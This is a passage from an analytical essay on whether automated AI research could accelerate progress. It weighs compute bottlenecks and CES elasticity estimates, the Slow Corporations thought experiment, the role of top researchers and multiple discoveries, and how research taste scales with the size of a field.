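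| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wage levels used to predict company wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as similar throughout, which is true of the frontier version but less true of the compute version. With different compute prices, the compute version's estimate drops to 0.89, which would make labor and compute slight complements, although the standard error of 0.10 leaves Cobb-Douglas possible. From 2020 onwards, the estimate is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it doesn't clearly show that they are substitutes.

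The frontier version has a worse problem because Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a fixed third of training compute, which keeps the number of frontier experiments constant in their data. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed. The equation explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, but this is much weaker evidence than it seems because the same training compute figures appear on both sides.

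The data also do not settle which version describes research correctly. Whitfill and Wu point out that the compute version has better data. But if that version were right, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed completely.

Even a perfect estimate based on companies' past spending would have described only how they substitute between chips and ordinary employees. Companies could not hire researchers who think 30 times as fast as a person, so their past spending is no evidence of how well such researchers could make up for scarce compute.

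The value of σ affects whether AI that has taken over research could cause a software explosion without new chips. If σ is above 1, this is possible when λ exceeds β, the condition in the previous section. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that it would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find and even a human team of constant size would produce accelerating progress. They consider this fairly implausible.

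### Would compute hold back AI researchers?

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic. He first presents the case against his view. Economists' estimates of ρ in other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. At those values, with equal weights, unlimited labor could speed up progress by a factor of only 2 to 100. Critics at Epoch cited Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of σ = 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about 6. Because ideas get harder to find, progress would slow again after reaching the ceiling.

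Davidson replies in part that this evidence has limits. In the typical study, the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also compare larger and smaller workforces, not smarter or faster workers. And AI researchers can try out an idea on a small model first, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

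Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks. Davidson explains this with an argument from the economist Charles Jones. When a company suddenly gets more workers, it can't use them well with its existing equipment, but over the years it finds ways of working that suit its new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

He also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, so the same chips can run more experiments on such models. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the amount of AI labor rises in proportion to software efficiency, S. The exponents are those from the example above, with β at 0.65, the middle of Kwa's range. If each experiment needs as much compute as before, the growth rate is proportional to S^0.225 / S^0.65, and each tenfold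 gain in efficiency cuts it by 62%. But if the compute needed per experiment falls in inverse proportion to S, the growth rate is proportional to S^0.9 / S^0.65, and each tenfold gain raises it by 78%.

This only works if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful. A sceptic could object that researchers need experiments close to the frontier, which moves up as software improves. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of possible frontier experiments has fallen. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, at which fewer experiments would mean less progress regardless of staff. It's weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and larger training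 runs may have produced some of the measured progress.

Davidson also estimates ρ from the maximum possible speed-up. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labor, he finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This estimate depends entirely on his judgement of the maximum, and a sceptic who thought it was 5 would get a ρ of about −0.43 by the same method.

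Davidson adds that values of ρ within his range make little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. The table above suggests that the results diverge earlier, since with 1,000 times the labor, Cobb-Douglas already gives three times as much output as ρ = −0.2. Overall, he estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

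### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on March 2024 interviews that put a similar scenario to five current or former employees of leading AI companies. In the scenario, each employee of an AI company would have 30 digital copies with the same skills, and each copy would think 30 times as fast, for 900 times the cognitive labor. Compute for research would keep growing at its recent pace, and the company would have enough extra compute to run the copies.

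The researchers thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, though they stressed how uncertain they were. Most said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

They disagreed about how much better planning could help. One argued that many people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much anyone can improve. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that the copies might find more of those. Another suggestion was that large gains would come from avoiding conceptual mistakes, such as running an experiment and realising afterwards that it addressed the wrong question.

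Small experiments would benefit most from the additional labor, since writing the code takes much of the time. But a method can fail on a small model and work on a large one. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that tested it only on the smaller models could wrongly discard it. Other work, such as writing better prompts or fine-tuning specialised models, uses little compute at any scale.

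In a Cobb-Douglas equation, a speed-up of 2 to 20 from 900 times the labor implies an α between 0.10 and 0.44, which includes nearly all of Kwa's range. The comparison is loose, because a factor of 30 in the 900-fold increase comes from faster thinking, which has no parallelization penalty. Nine hundred times as many ordinary employees would probably achieve less. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software progress would initially be 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, once AI systems did all AI research.

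The five interviewees are a very small sample and came from the interviewers' professional networks. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. They answered before coding agents became a normal part of research, so they had to imagine abundant labor that companies can now partly observe.

### Slow corporations

People may find it easier to judge how much a company would lose with less labor than how much it would gain with more. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use this to argue for a large speed-up. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute. (The last row of the table follows from their figures.)

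| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at today's median for leading companies | Mixed, as after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips × years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
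| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. They get 50 years of thinking time in one calendar year, during which 10 million chips do as much computation as 200,000 chips would in 50 years.

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. He argues that if losing that much labor makes a company roughly ten times less productive, gaining even more labor should make it at least ten times more productive. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would be about 20 times as productive as NormalCorp. Someone who thinks AutomatedCorp would hardly beat NormalCorp has to explain why more labor would stop helping at just the level today's companies have.

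Greenblatt and Lifland allow for some differences between adding and removing labor. Because crowding gets worse as a workforce grows, they cut SlowCorp's staff only 5-fold but increase AutomatedCorp's 50-fold. They also suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks instead of one if the short time for starting and finishing a project affects the reader's intuition.

A harder objection is that NormalCorp has adjusted its spending so that another dollar spent on chips adds about as much as another dollar spent on staff. Moving far from that balance in either direction could be bad. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a farm with a hundredth of the water would lose most of its crop, but one with 100 times the water would gain little.

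A CES equation produces this pattern. The calculation here ignores staff quality and the parallelization penalty, and gives labor and compute equal weight at NormalCorp. SlowCorp has 250 times less labor than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times more. With σ at 0.71, SlowCorp would be 57 times less productive than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp would be only 5 times more productive. The figures would be 16 and 50 under Cobb-Douglas. The thought experiment therefore doesn't rule out a compute bottleneck, because SlowCorp could do terribly even if AutomatedCorp gained only modestly.

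Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that today's companies are at such a special point. Compute for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. Labor and compute have both stayed useful throughout that growth. Companies also can't pay people to think 50 times as fast, so the present speed of research staff isn't the result of a careful balance.

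But compute grew over more than a decade, which gave companies time to develop training methods, software and habits that suit their ratio of people to chips. A SlowCorp that suddenly appeared today would be almost helpless, since large training runs take longer than the one week it has. If it had always worked under those conditions, it would have automated much of the routine testing and designed training runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but it's hard to guess by how much, and Greenblatt's factor of ten depends on that guess. AutomatedCorp would also have to adapt to having one chip per researcher, although its staff would have 50 subjective years to do so.

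Greenblatt and Lifland argue that the present level of labor isn't special. They imagine aliens who have as much compute as people do but think 50 times more slowly, and whose best researchers match the human median. The aliens could use the wheat argument to conclude that more labor would hardly help them, but human companies would prove them wrong.

The aliens could tell if labor were their bottleneck, because many of their chips would stand idle while nobody had time to write experiments. Human researchers instead report a queue of experiments waiting for chips, so today's companies are probably closer than the aliens to the point where compute limits progress. The queue doesn't prove that they have reached that point, because better researchers might run only the most informative tenth of the experiments.

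The disagreement then depends on how large experiments must be to be useful. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objects that the ten-million-fold growth was in total compute, and that the number of experiments near the frontier did not grow in the same way. One reply is that AutomatedCorp could choose a lower frontier, aiming for training runs of about 10^25 operations, perhaps a thousandth of the largest run its compute would allow, and run many experiments close to that size. It would give up the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it might recover quickly if research went 20 times as fast. This approach would fail if the next important methods work only on larger models, as may have been the case for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

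## Whether a few top researchers matter more than the average

The equations for research labor count people or hours, so they treat one researcher as interchangeable with another. A common objection is that AI progress depends on a small number of exceptional researchers, and that a forecaster who counts everyone is counting the wrong thing. The argument has three premises:

1. Most progress comes from a few ideas.
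2. A few people produce most of those ideas.
3. Without those people, the ideas would have come much later.

The conclusion depends on all three. Suppose one researcher had an idea that doubled software efficiency, and a rival was a month away from the same idea. Losing the first researcher would have delayed the field by only a month.

### Do a few ideas account for most progress?

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to work out which innovations were responsible.

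They started with a small modern transformer, swapped individual components for older versions, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most swaps increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, gave only a 7.9-fold gain in efficiency at this scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

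The next experiment compared LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the much larger training runs of 2023. They also calculated the gain from "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text.

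| Innovation | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the explained gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. On that scale a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a 10-fold gain.

Two ideas therefore account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. A further factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. If it consists of many small improvements, the transformer's share of the total gain falls to 59%, and the two ideas together still account for 72%.

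The extrapolation is a bigger worry, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size. The two ideas kept a majority share when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference in scaling between LSTMs and transformers by 25%. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

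*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies' growing purchases of compute may have led researchers to develop methods that work best at large scale. The same people might have found methods that worked better at small scale if compute had stayed scarce. If this is right, the transformer's 352-fold gain depended on spending decisions as well as on an unusually good idea.

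The evidence that a few big ideas drove progress is weaker for the period since 2019. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 analysis by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, combined published model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data brought a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better model designs brought a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain, not the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would suggest. The comparison leaves out the largest single innovation, the transformer, because even the oldest design already used it.

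The better data came from scraping more of the web and filtering it more carefully. Ryan Greenblatt told Patel and Han that much of this looks like work automated researchers could do by trial and error. It seems to need many competent experiments more than a rare insight. The experiments were also small, and Patel and Han think filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text. They also think better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a measure of efficiency at small scale would not capture.

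Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that most software progress might come from data quality, and that much of the measured gain might come from a handful of methods that work better at scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that two well-known estimates of total software progress, in which the compute needed for training halves every six or eight months, are both misleading.

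Premise one is therefore plausible for the period when the transformer replaced the LSTM, but doubtful for the years since. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may have been another big change. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that they brought a gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, although they also cost much more to run.

### Do a few people produce most of the ideas?

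Eight people wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, and 22 wrote the Chinchilla paper. The two advances account for 88% of the explained gain, but giving these 30 people all the credit would leave out the work of others. The transformer was built from earlier work, including the attention mechanism that other researchers had already added to translation systems, and its inventors could not have shown its value at scale without engineers and chips.

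Scientific output in general is very unequal. In 1926, Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, Lotka's law implies that the 6% of authors with at least ten papers write about 45% of the total.

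Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis found a similar pattern in *The Best and the Rest* (2012), which covered 198 samples and more than 630,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A power law usually fitted the data better than a bell curve, under which extreme results are much rarer. This is limited evidence for a power law, because publications and prizes cannot go below zero and most people have few of them, so a bell curve was always likely to fit badly. Other skewed distributions with much thinner tails than a power law might fit just as well.

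The inequality can be even greater when success is measured by money or fame. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, account for more than two-thirds of the total market value. Bestselling authors differ almost as much. Those in the top 1% spend more than 25 times as long on the New York Times list as the median bestselling author.

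However, equally able researchers can have unequal results. Imagine 1,000 equally able researchers who produce an average of 0.1 breakthroughs each in a career, purely by chance. About 905 of them will have none, 90 will have one and five will have two or more. All the breakthroughs will have come from fewer than 10% of the researchers, and an observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the rest were less able.

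Repeated success is better evidence of ability. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 researchers average 0.91 breakthroughs each and the other 900 average 0.01. The field still makes about 100 breakthroughs, but about 23 people have two or more, rather than five. A forecaster with a complete list of breakthroughs could tell these two fields apart.

But a researcher with one famous paper gets better collaborators, more compute and more attention for the next one. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the biblical line that those who have will be given more. Two equally able researchers can therefore end up with very different records if one is lucky early on.

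This matters for hiring as well as for forecasting. *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats research performance as heavy-tailed and partly predictable. It suggests that someone who moves from the 80th percentile of a field to the 90th or 95th might expect to produce several times as much. If luck and accumulated advantage cause most of the inequality, the gain from choosing better people would be much smaller.

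### What happens when a star dies

Economists have studied what happens when a leading scientist dies unexpectedly, to separate the person's contribution from the advantages that surround them. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang looked at the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

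The lasting fall suggests that the stars contributed something their collaborators could not easily replace. The fall was also fairly small. If a star had 50 collaborators, the total loss would equal the output of about three or four of them, plus whatever the star would have produced alone.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that after a star scientist's death, collaborators published less in the star's area, but outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. A dominant scientist may discourage people with other approaches from entering the area, even without trying to.

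This is a serious problem for the outlier argument, since a star's record can include work that others would otherwise have done. But the evidence comes from life scientists who were already famous when they died, and many of them had probably had their best ideas years earlier. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how much young, unknown researchers matter when they are about to make a breakthrough like the transformer.

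AI companies also differ from a field of independent laboratories in who can use the resources a top researcher leaves behind. After a star biologist died, outsiders could apply for the grants the star would have received. If the head of research at an AI company leaves, a successor takes over the company's chips, and researchers outside the company still cannot use them.

### Would the ideas have come anyway?

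Merton argued that a discovery becomes likely once the earlier work it depends on has been done. As evidence, he collected 264 cases in which two or more people had made the same discovery independently. The psychologist Dean Simonton later extended the list to 1,434.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for such cases automatically, with a measure called the disruption index. For each paper, they counted later papers that cite it but none of its references (i), papers that cite both (j), and papers that cite only its references (k):

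D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both and 30 cite only its references, D is 0.5. A high value suggests the new paper has replaced the work it was based on. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 influential papers with high D values and grouped those that had replaced the same earlier paper. They interpret each group as a multiple discovery.

For example, Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA replaced an incorrect model by Pauling and Corey, as did a paper by Franklin and Gosling from the same year. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing reformulated Gödel's results on the limits of mathematics by different methods, within about a year of each other. Li and colleagues conclude that science would have advanced even if the less famous version had been the one adopted.

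Two papers can replace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. Li and colleagues found that highly disruptive papers share a field label with their most-cited reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% by chance. This shows that the two papers are usually about related subjects, but not that either could have taken the other's place. The discoveries in the DNA example were also not fully independent, because Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data.

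A second result in the paper seems to weaken its conclusion. Merton's model implies that the number of discoverers per idea follows a Poisson distribution, as it would if every idea were equally ready to be found. Li and colleagues instead found a long tail, in which many ideas had few discoverers but a small number had a lot.

If every idea has an average of three independent discoverers, the chance that nobody finds a given idea is about 5%. If instead half the ideas average 5.5 discoverers and the other half 0.5, the overall average is still three, but the chance rises to about 31%, and almost all of the missed ideas are in the second half. Ideas that very few people were likely to find may therefore depend heavily on individuals, even if most famous ideas do not.

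Lists of multiple discoveries can't show how common such ideas are, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made and ideas that nobody has had yet.

### How much a delay matters

Li and colleagues accept that funding and collaboration affect when a breakthrough happens. A forecaster mostly cares about that timing, so knowing that somebody would have had the idea eventually isn't enough.

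A delayed idea can't push back a later milestone by more than the idea's own delay, or by more than the time other progress would take to make up for its absence. At the recent growth rate in effective compute, about 10.7-fold a year, other progress would take roughly a year to make up for a missing idea worth a factor of ten. Getting that idea six months late would therefore delay any milestone by at most six months, while getting it five years late would delay any milestone by at most about a year.

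By the same calculation, the transformer's 352-fold gain would be worth about two and a half years of progress at 2023 scale. This leaves out anything other researchers built on the transformer and assumes the rest of progress would have continued at the same speed. If an idea makes many others possible, going without it would delay progress by longer.

An idea can also arrive before anyone can use it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme model:

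C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose capability is limited by the lower of two quantities, the quality of the available methods and training compute. If both are 100, an idea that raises the quality of methods to 1,000 adds nothing to capability until compute grows. The transformer is a less extreme case, but if somebody had invented it in 2012, most of the gain would still have come only with bigger training runs.

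Researchers with good judgement may have more influence when a method looks mediocre in small tests and shows its benefit only at scale, because a company then has to risk a lot of compute before it has clear evidence. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better. Someone who recognises such a method early could bring it into use years before ordinary testing would.

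Delays matter more to a company than to the field. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the leader has about 3.3 times as much as a company six months behind. One researcher might make that six-month difference to a company but have almost no effect on when the first company reaches a milestone.

Competition probably shortens the delay for the field as a whole. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model in January 2025. DeepSeek knew by then that the approach could work, so its model wasn't a fully independent discovery. Still, the four-month gap suggests that once one company has shown that something is possible, competitors may need months rather than years to follow, even if the first company doesn't publish its method.

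If AI systems take over research, short delays could slow progress more than they do now. An idea that improves the AI researchers speeds up the search for the next idea, so finding it six months late also delays the ideas that would have followed. But more AI researchers would be looking for the same idea, which should make long delays rarer.

### How the AI Futures Model represents top researchers

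The AI Futures Model expresses differences among researchers through research taste. Taste follows a lognormal distribution, which means that each step of one standard deviation multiplies it by the same factor. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. Those two values determine the rest:

| Position among researchers | Research taste |
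|---|---|
| Median | 1.0 |
| 90th percentile | 1.7 |
| 99th percentile | 2.7 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.7 |

The best researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. That is a large difference for an employer, but the inequality among start-ups is far greater. The top 1% of researchers have only 2.9% of the total research taste (value per experiment), and the top 10% have about 20%.

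In the AI Futures Model, the top 1% of researchers have a smaller share of total taste than the top 1% would have in the positive half of an ordinary bell curve, which a commenter on *How much does performance differ between people* puts at about 3.5%. Statisticians often call the lognormal heavy-tailed, which can therefore mislead here. The model's researchers also differ less than 80,000 Hours suggests. Moving from the 80th to the 95th percentile raises taste by a factor of only 1.4, although total output could differ by more because a better researcher may also run more experiments.

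The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters have an empirical basis and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Its evidence for the shape of the taste distribution is a survey with 12 respondents. If taste grows by a constant factor per standard deviation, that factor should be the same whether it is measured from the 90th percentile to the best researcher or from the median to the best. The ratio between the two measurements was 1.01 assuming a population of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 assuming 100, both close to the predicted value of 1.

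But the project advises treating these answers with great caution, and the test is not very sensitive. With 1,000 researchers, about 60% of the distance from the median to the top lies above the 90th percentile, so the two growth rates mostly measure the same people. The twelve respondents could also share a mistaken impression of how good the best researchers are.

The model then sets a company's taste to the average of its researchers' taste. In a company of 1,000 people with this distribution, the average is 1.09. If the person with a taste of 3.7 left, the average would fall by about 0.25%. Losing the top ten would lower it by only about 2%.

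Kwa objected that top researchers should count for more than this because they can set research directions for others. A researcher with excellent taste may decide what a hundred colleagues work on, and the colleagues' experiments would then benefit from that researcher's taste as well as their own.

This could change the result a lot. Suppose the ten best researchers in the company of 1,000 decided how to use half the experiment compute, and the others decided how to use the rest. The ten have an average taste of about 3.1 and the others about 1.07, so the company's taste would be 2.1 instead of 1.09. If the ten left and average colleagues took over their decisions, the company's taste would fall by almost half.

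The AI Futures Project replied that it had planned to replace the average with another way of combining researchers, but had run out of time. A more faithful version would have to give each person and each AI system a compute budget, which would make the model much more complicated. The project also said the model does not represent how human and AI taste might complement each other.

The average leaves out the influence of research leaders, while the calculation with ten leaders assumes that a company has correctly chosen its best people and that their colleagues follow their advice. Real companies are probably between these two cases. Leaders also have limited time, so they may judge each experiment less well as they direct more.

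The gap between top and median researchers affects the forecast for AI systems too. The model uses the best human researcher as a milestone and assumes that AI taste grows by the same factor per standard deviation as human taste. Kwa questioned whether this holds far beyond the human range. Under that assumption, an AI system nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median taste, and nobody knows whether ideas that much better exist. The project replied that the full model includes limits that slow this growth.

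A larger gap makes it more likely that better taste could produce accelerating progress without more compute or better coding. In the December 2025 version, with the median parameters, each doubling of the speed of AI research takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. The project partly guessed the size of the gap from impressions of human researchers, and that guess affects how AI systems behave in the model.

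### Can anyone recognise good taste?

To benefit from its best researchers, a company has to know who they are, or at least which of their proposals are good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested something close to this by asking ten AI safety researchers to rate 135 research proposals that an AI model had written. Before any discussion, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

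After researchers discussed their ratings in pairs, agreement rose to 68% for judgements in which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the comparisons with a clear difference in scores and estimated that experienced researchers would agree with 77% of them.

This counts against the idea that taste is a single quantity that colleagues can easily see. If two experienced people disagree almost half the time about which proposal is better, either at least one of them is often wrong or they want different things. But many of the disagreements may have been trivial, because the same AI model wrote all the proposals, and pairs written for the same question may have been about equally good.

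Nobody carried out the proposals, so the study measures agreement rather than accuracy. A researcher who disagreed with everyone else could have been right. Taste might also be easier to recognise in work on training efficiency, where experiments produce numbers anyone can check, than in safety research, where even finished work can be hard to judge. A better test would be to give researchers the same compute, let each choose a series of experiments, and compare the resulting gains over several rounds.

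### What the pay offers show

AI companies have been willing to pay some individual researchers very large sums. In the summer of 2025, the New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. By 2026, high pay had spread beyond a few stars. Staff costs at Anthropic averaged more than $100,000 a month per employee.

Pay depends on the resources a person controls as well as on ability, so an offer of $62.5 million a year doesn't necessarily mean that one person is worth dozens of ordinary researchers. By a rough estimate, Anthropic used $5.9 million of R&D compute a year for each technical employee in the first half of 2026. If a researcher with a taste of 3.7 replaced one with a taste of 1 and used the same amount of compute, the extra value would be about $15 million a year, assuming the company's average research is worth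 what its compute costs.

That is already a huge salary, and it follows from a fairly modest difference in taste. To justify $62.5 million, the researcher would have to direct about four times as much compute as the average employee, which is quite possible for someone who leads a small team. The calculation is only illustrative, because it applies Anthropic's spending to an offer from Meta, but it shows that a huge salary is compatible with a distribution in which the top 1% of researchers have less than 3% of the total taste. As compute budgets grow, offers could rise even if the differences among researchers stay the same.

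Such an offer, like any wage, reflects the researcher's value to one employer. When Meta hires a researcher from OpenAI, Meta gains at OpenAI's expense, and the field as a whole may gain nothing. An employer may be paying partly for knowledge of a competitor's methods, which speeds up its own work without producing a new idea. A company that has fallen behind may bid more than the leader would for the same person, because it has more to learn. If several companies estimate a researcher's value, the one that overestimates it most is likely to make the highest offer.

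The offer can also be far below a researcher's value to the field. For example, Google's competitors built their products on the published transformer, so Google would never have paid the inventors close to what the transformer was worth to everyone.

Companies base these offers mainly on what a person has done or knows. The offers are therefore reasonable evidence that employers see large differences among established researchers and that those researchers can direct valuable resources, but poor evidence of how long the field would take to reach an idea if one of them worked on something else.

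## How the size of a field affects its best researcher and best idea

A larger field is more likely to contain someone exceptional, simply because it contains more people. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the ability to make a particular breakthrough, and each researcher is an independent pick from the same population. A single researcher then has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of falling short. The chance that everyone in a field of N people falls short is that fraction multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one of them reaches the standard is

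1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is the share of people who reach it, here 1/10,000.

| Researchers | Average number who reach the standard | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Growth from 1,000 to 10,000 people raises the chance of having at least one such person about sixfold. The next tenfold increase can't raise it sixfold again, because it is already 63%. But if only one person in a million had the ability, a field of 10,000 would have a 1% chance, and tenfold growth would raise it to almost 10%. How much growth helps therefore depends on how rare the required ability is, which nobody knows in advance.

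The last column is relevant to whether someone else would have had the same idea anyway. A field of 10,000 that has one such person often has nobody to replace them. A field of 100,000 has about nine others, so losing one would probably delay the idea much less.

### How good the best person is likely to be

A forecaster can also estimate the best researcher's ability as the level that, on average, one person in the field exceeds. In a field of 1,000, that is the 99.9th percentile, which the AI Futures Model sets at 3.7 times the median research taste. The model uses a lognormal distribution in which each standard deviation above the median multiplies taste by about 1.53, and the 99.9th percentile is 3.09 standard deviations above the median. In a field of 10,000, the level rises to 3.72 standard deviations, or 4.8 times the median taste. In a field of 100,000, it rises to 4.26 standard deviations,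 or 6.1 times the median.

The best researcher in a field of 100,000 would therefore typically have only about 1.6 times the taste of the best in a field of 1,000. This depends heavily on assuming a lognormal curve. Under a Pareto curve, the share of people above a given level falls as a power of that level. If the exponent is 2, a quarter as many people exceed twice the level. The best researcher's taste then grows with the square root of the field's size, so each tenfold growth of the field multiplies it by about 3.2.

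The table compares five curves, all with a median of 1 and a 99.9th percentile of 3.7.

| Curve | Typical best of 1,000 | Typical best of 10,000 | Typical best of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Exponential | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Lognormal | 3.7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Pareto, exponent 4.75 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| Lognormal up to 3.7, then Pareto with exponent 2 | 3.7 | 11.7 | 37 |

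The data barely distinguish these curves. The exponential and the lognormal differ by only about 1% at the 90th and 99th percentiles. The last curve is identical to the lognormal for 99.9% of people, so in a field of 1,000 the two differ for roughly one person. Even a perfect measurement of that person's taste would not show which curve is right, because the best of 1,000 would be below 4.8 about 90% of the time under the lognormal and about 55% of the time under the last curve. A best researcher with a taste of 4.5, for example, would fit either.

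Citation counts and company values have far heavier tails than the lognormal taste curve, which is a reason to take the lower rows seriously. But they reflect luck and accumulated advantage as well as ability, so they can't give the right exponent for taste.

The shape of the curve does not affect how often a field finds a new best researcher or idea. If 9,000 people join 1,000 and all come from the same population, the best of the 10,000 has a 90% chance of being a newcomer under any of these curves. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), Charles Jones compares this with weather records. If temperatures have no trend, the chance that the next day sets a record is about one divided by the number of days so far, whatever their distribution. The tail of the curve determines how far the new record exceeds the old one.

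### Who joins when a field grows

These calculations assume that newcomers are as able as the people already in the field, which may not be true. If universities and companies choose the most promising applicants first, further growth means accepting people they would once have turned down.

Suppose that 9,000 newcomers average half a standard deviation below the original 1,000. Their median taste on the lognormal curve is only modestly lower, at about 0.81, but far fewer of them reach the old one-in-1,000 level. A newcomer has to be 3.59 standard deviations above the newcomers' average to reach it, and only about one in 6,000 is. The 9,000 newcomers therefore supply about 1.5 such people, and the enlarged field has about 2.5, instead of the 10 it would have if the newcomers were as able as the original researchers. Its best researcher typically has a taste of 4.1, compared with 4.8 if the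 newcomers were equally able and 3.7 before the field grew.

If newcomers average one standard deviation lower, all 9,000 of them include only about 0.2 people at that level. The loss is much smaller with a heavier tail. Under the last curve in the table, the total still reaches nearly seven if newcomers' taste is 19% lower at every percentile.

Newcomers can also vary more in ability than the people already in the field. If they average half a standard deviation lower but their spread is 20% wider, then on the lognormal curve they supply about 12 people at the old one-in-1,000 level, more than if they had matched the original group in both average and spread. This could happen when a field starts to admit physicists, programmers and people without degrees, some of whom do badly and some unusually well. The newcomers' average ability would then be a misleading guide to what they add at the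 top.

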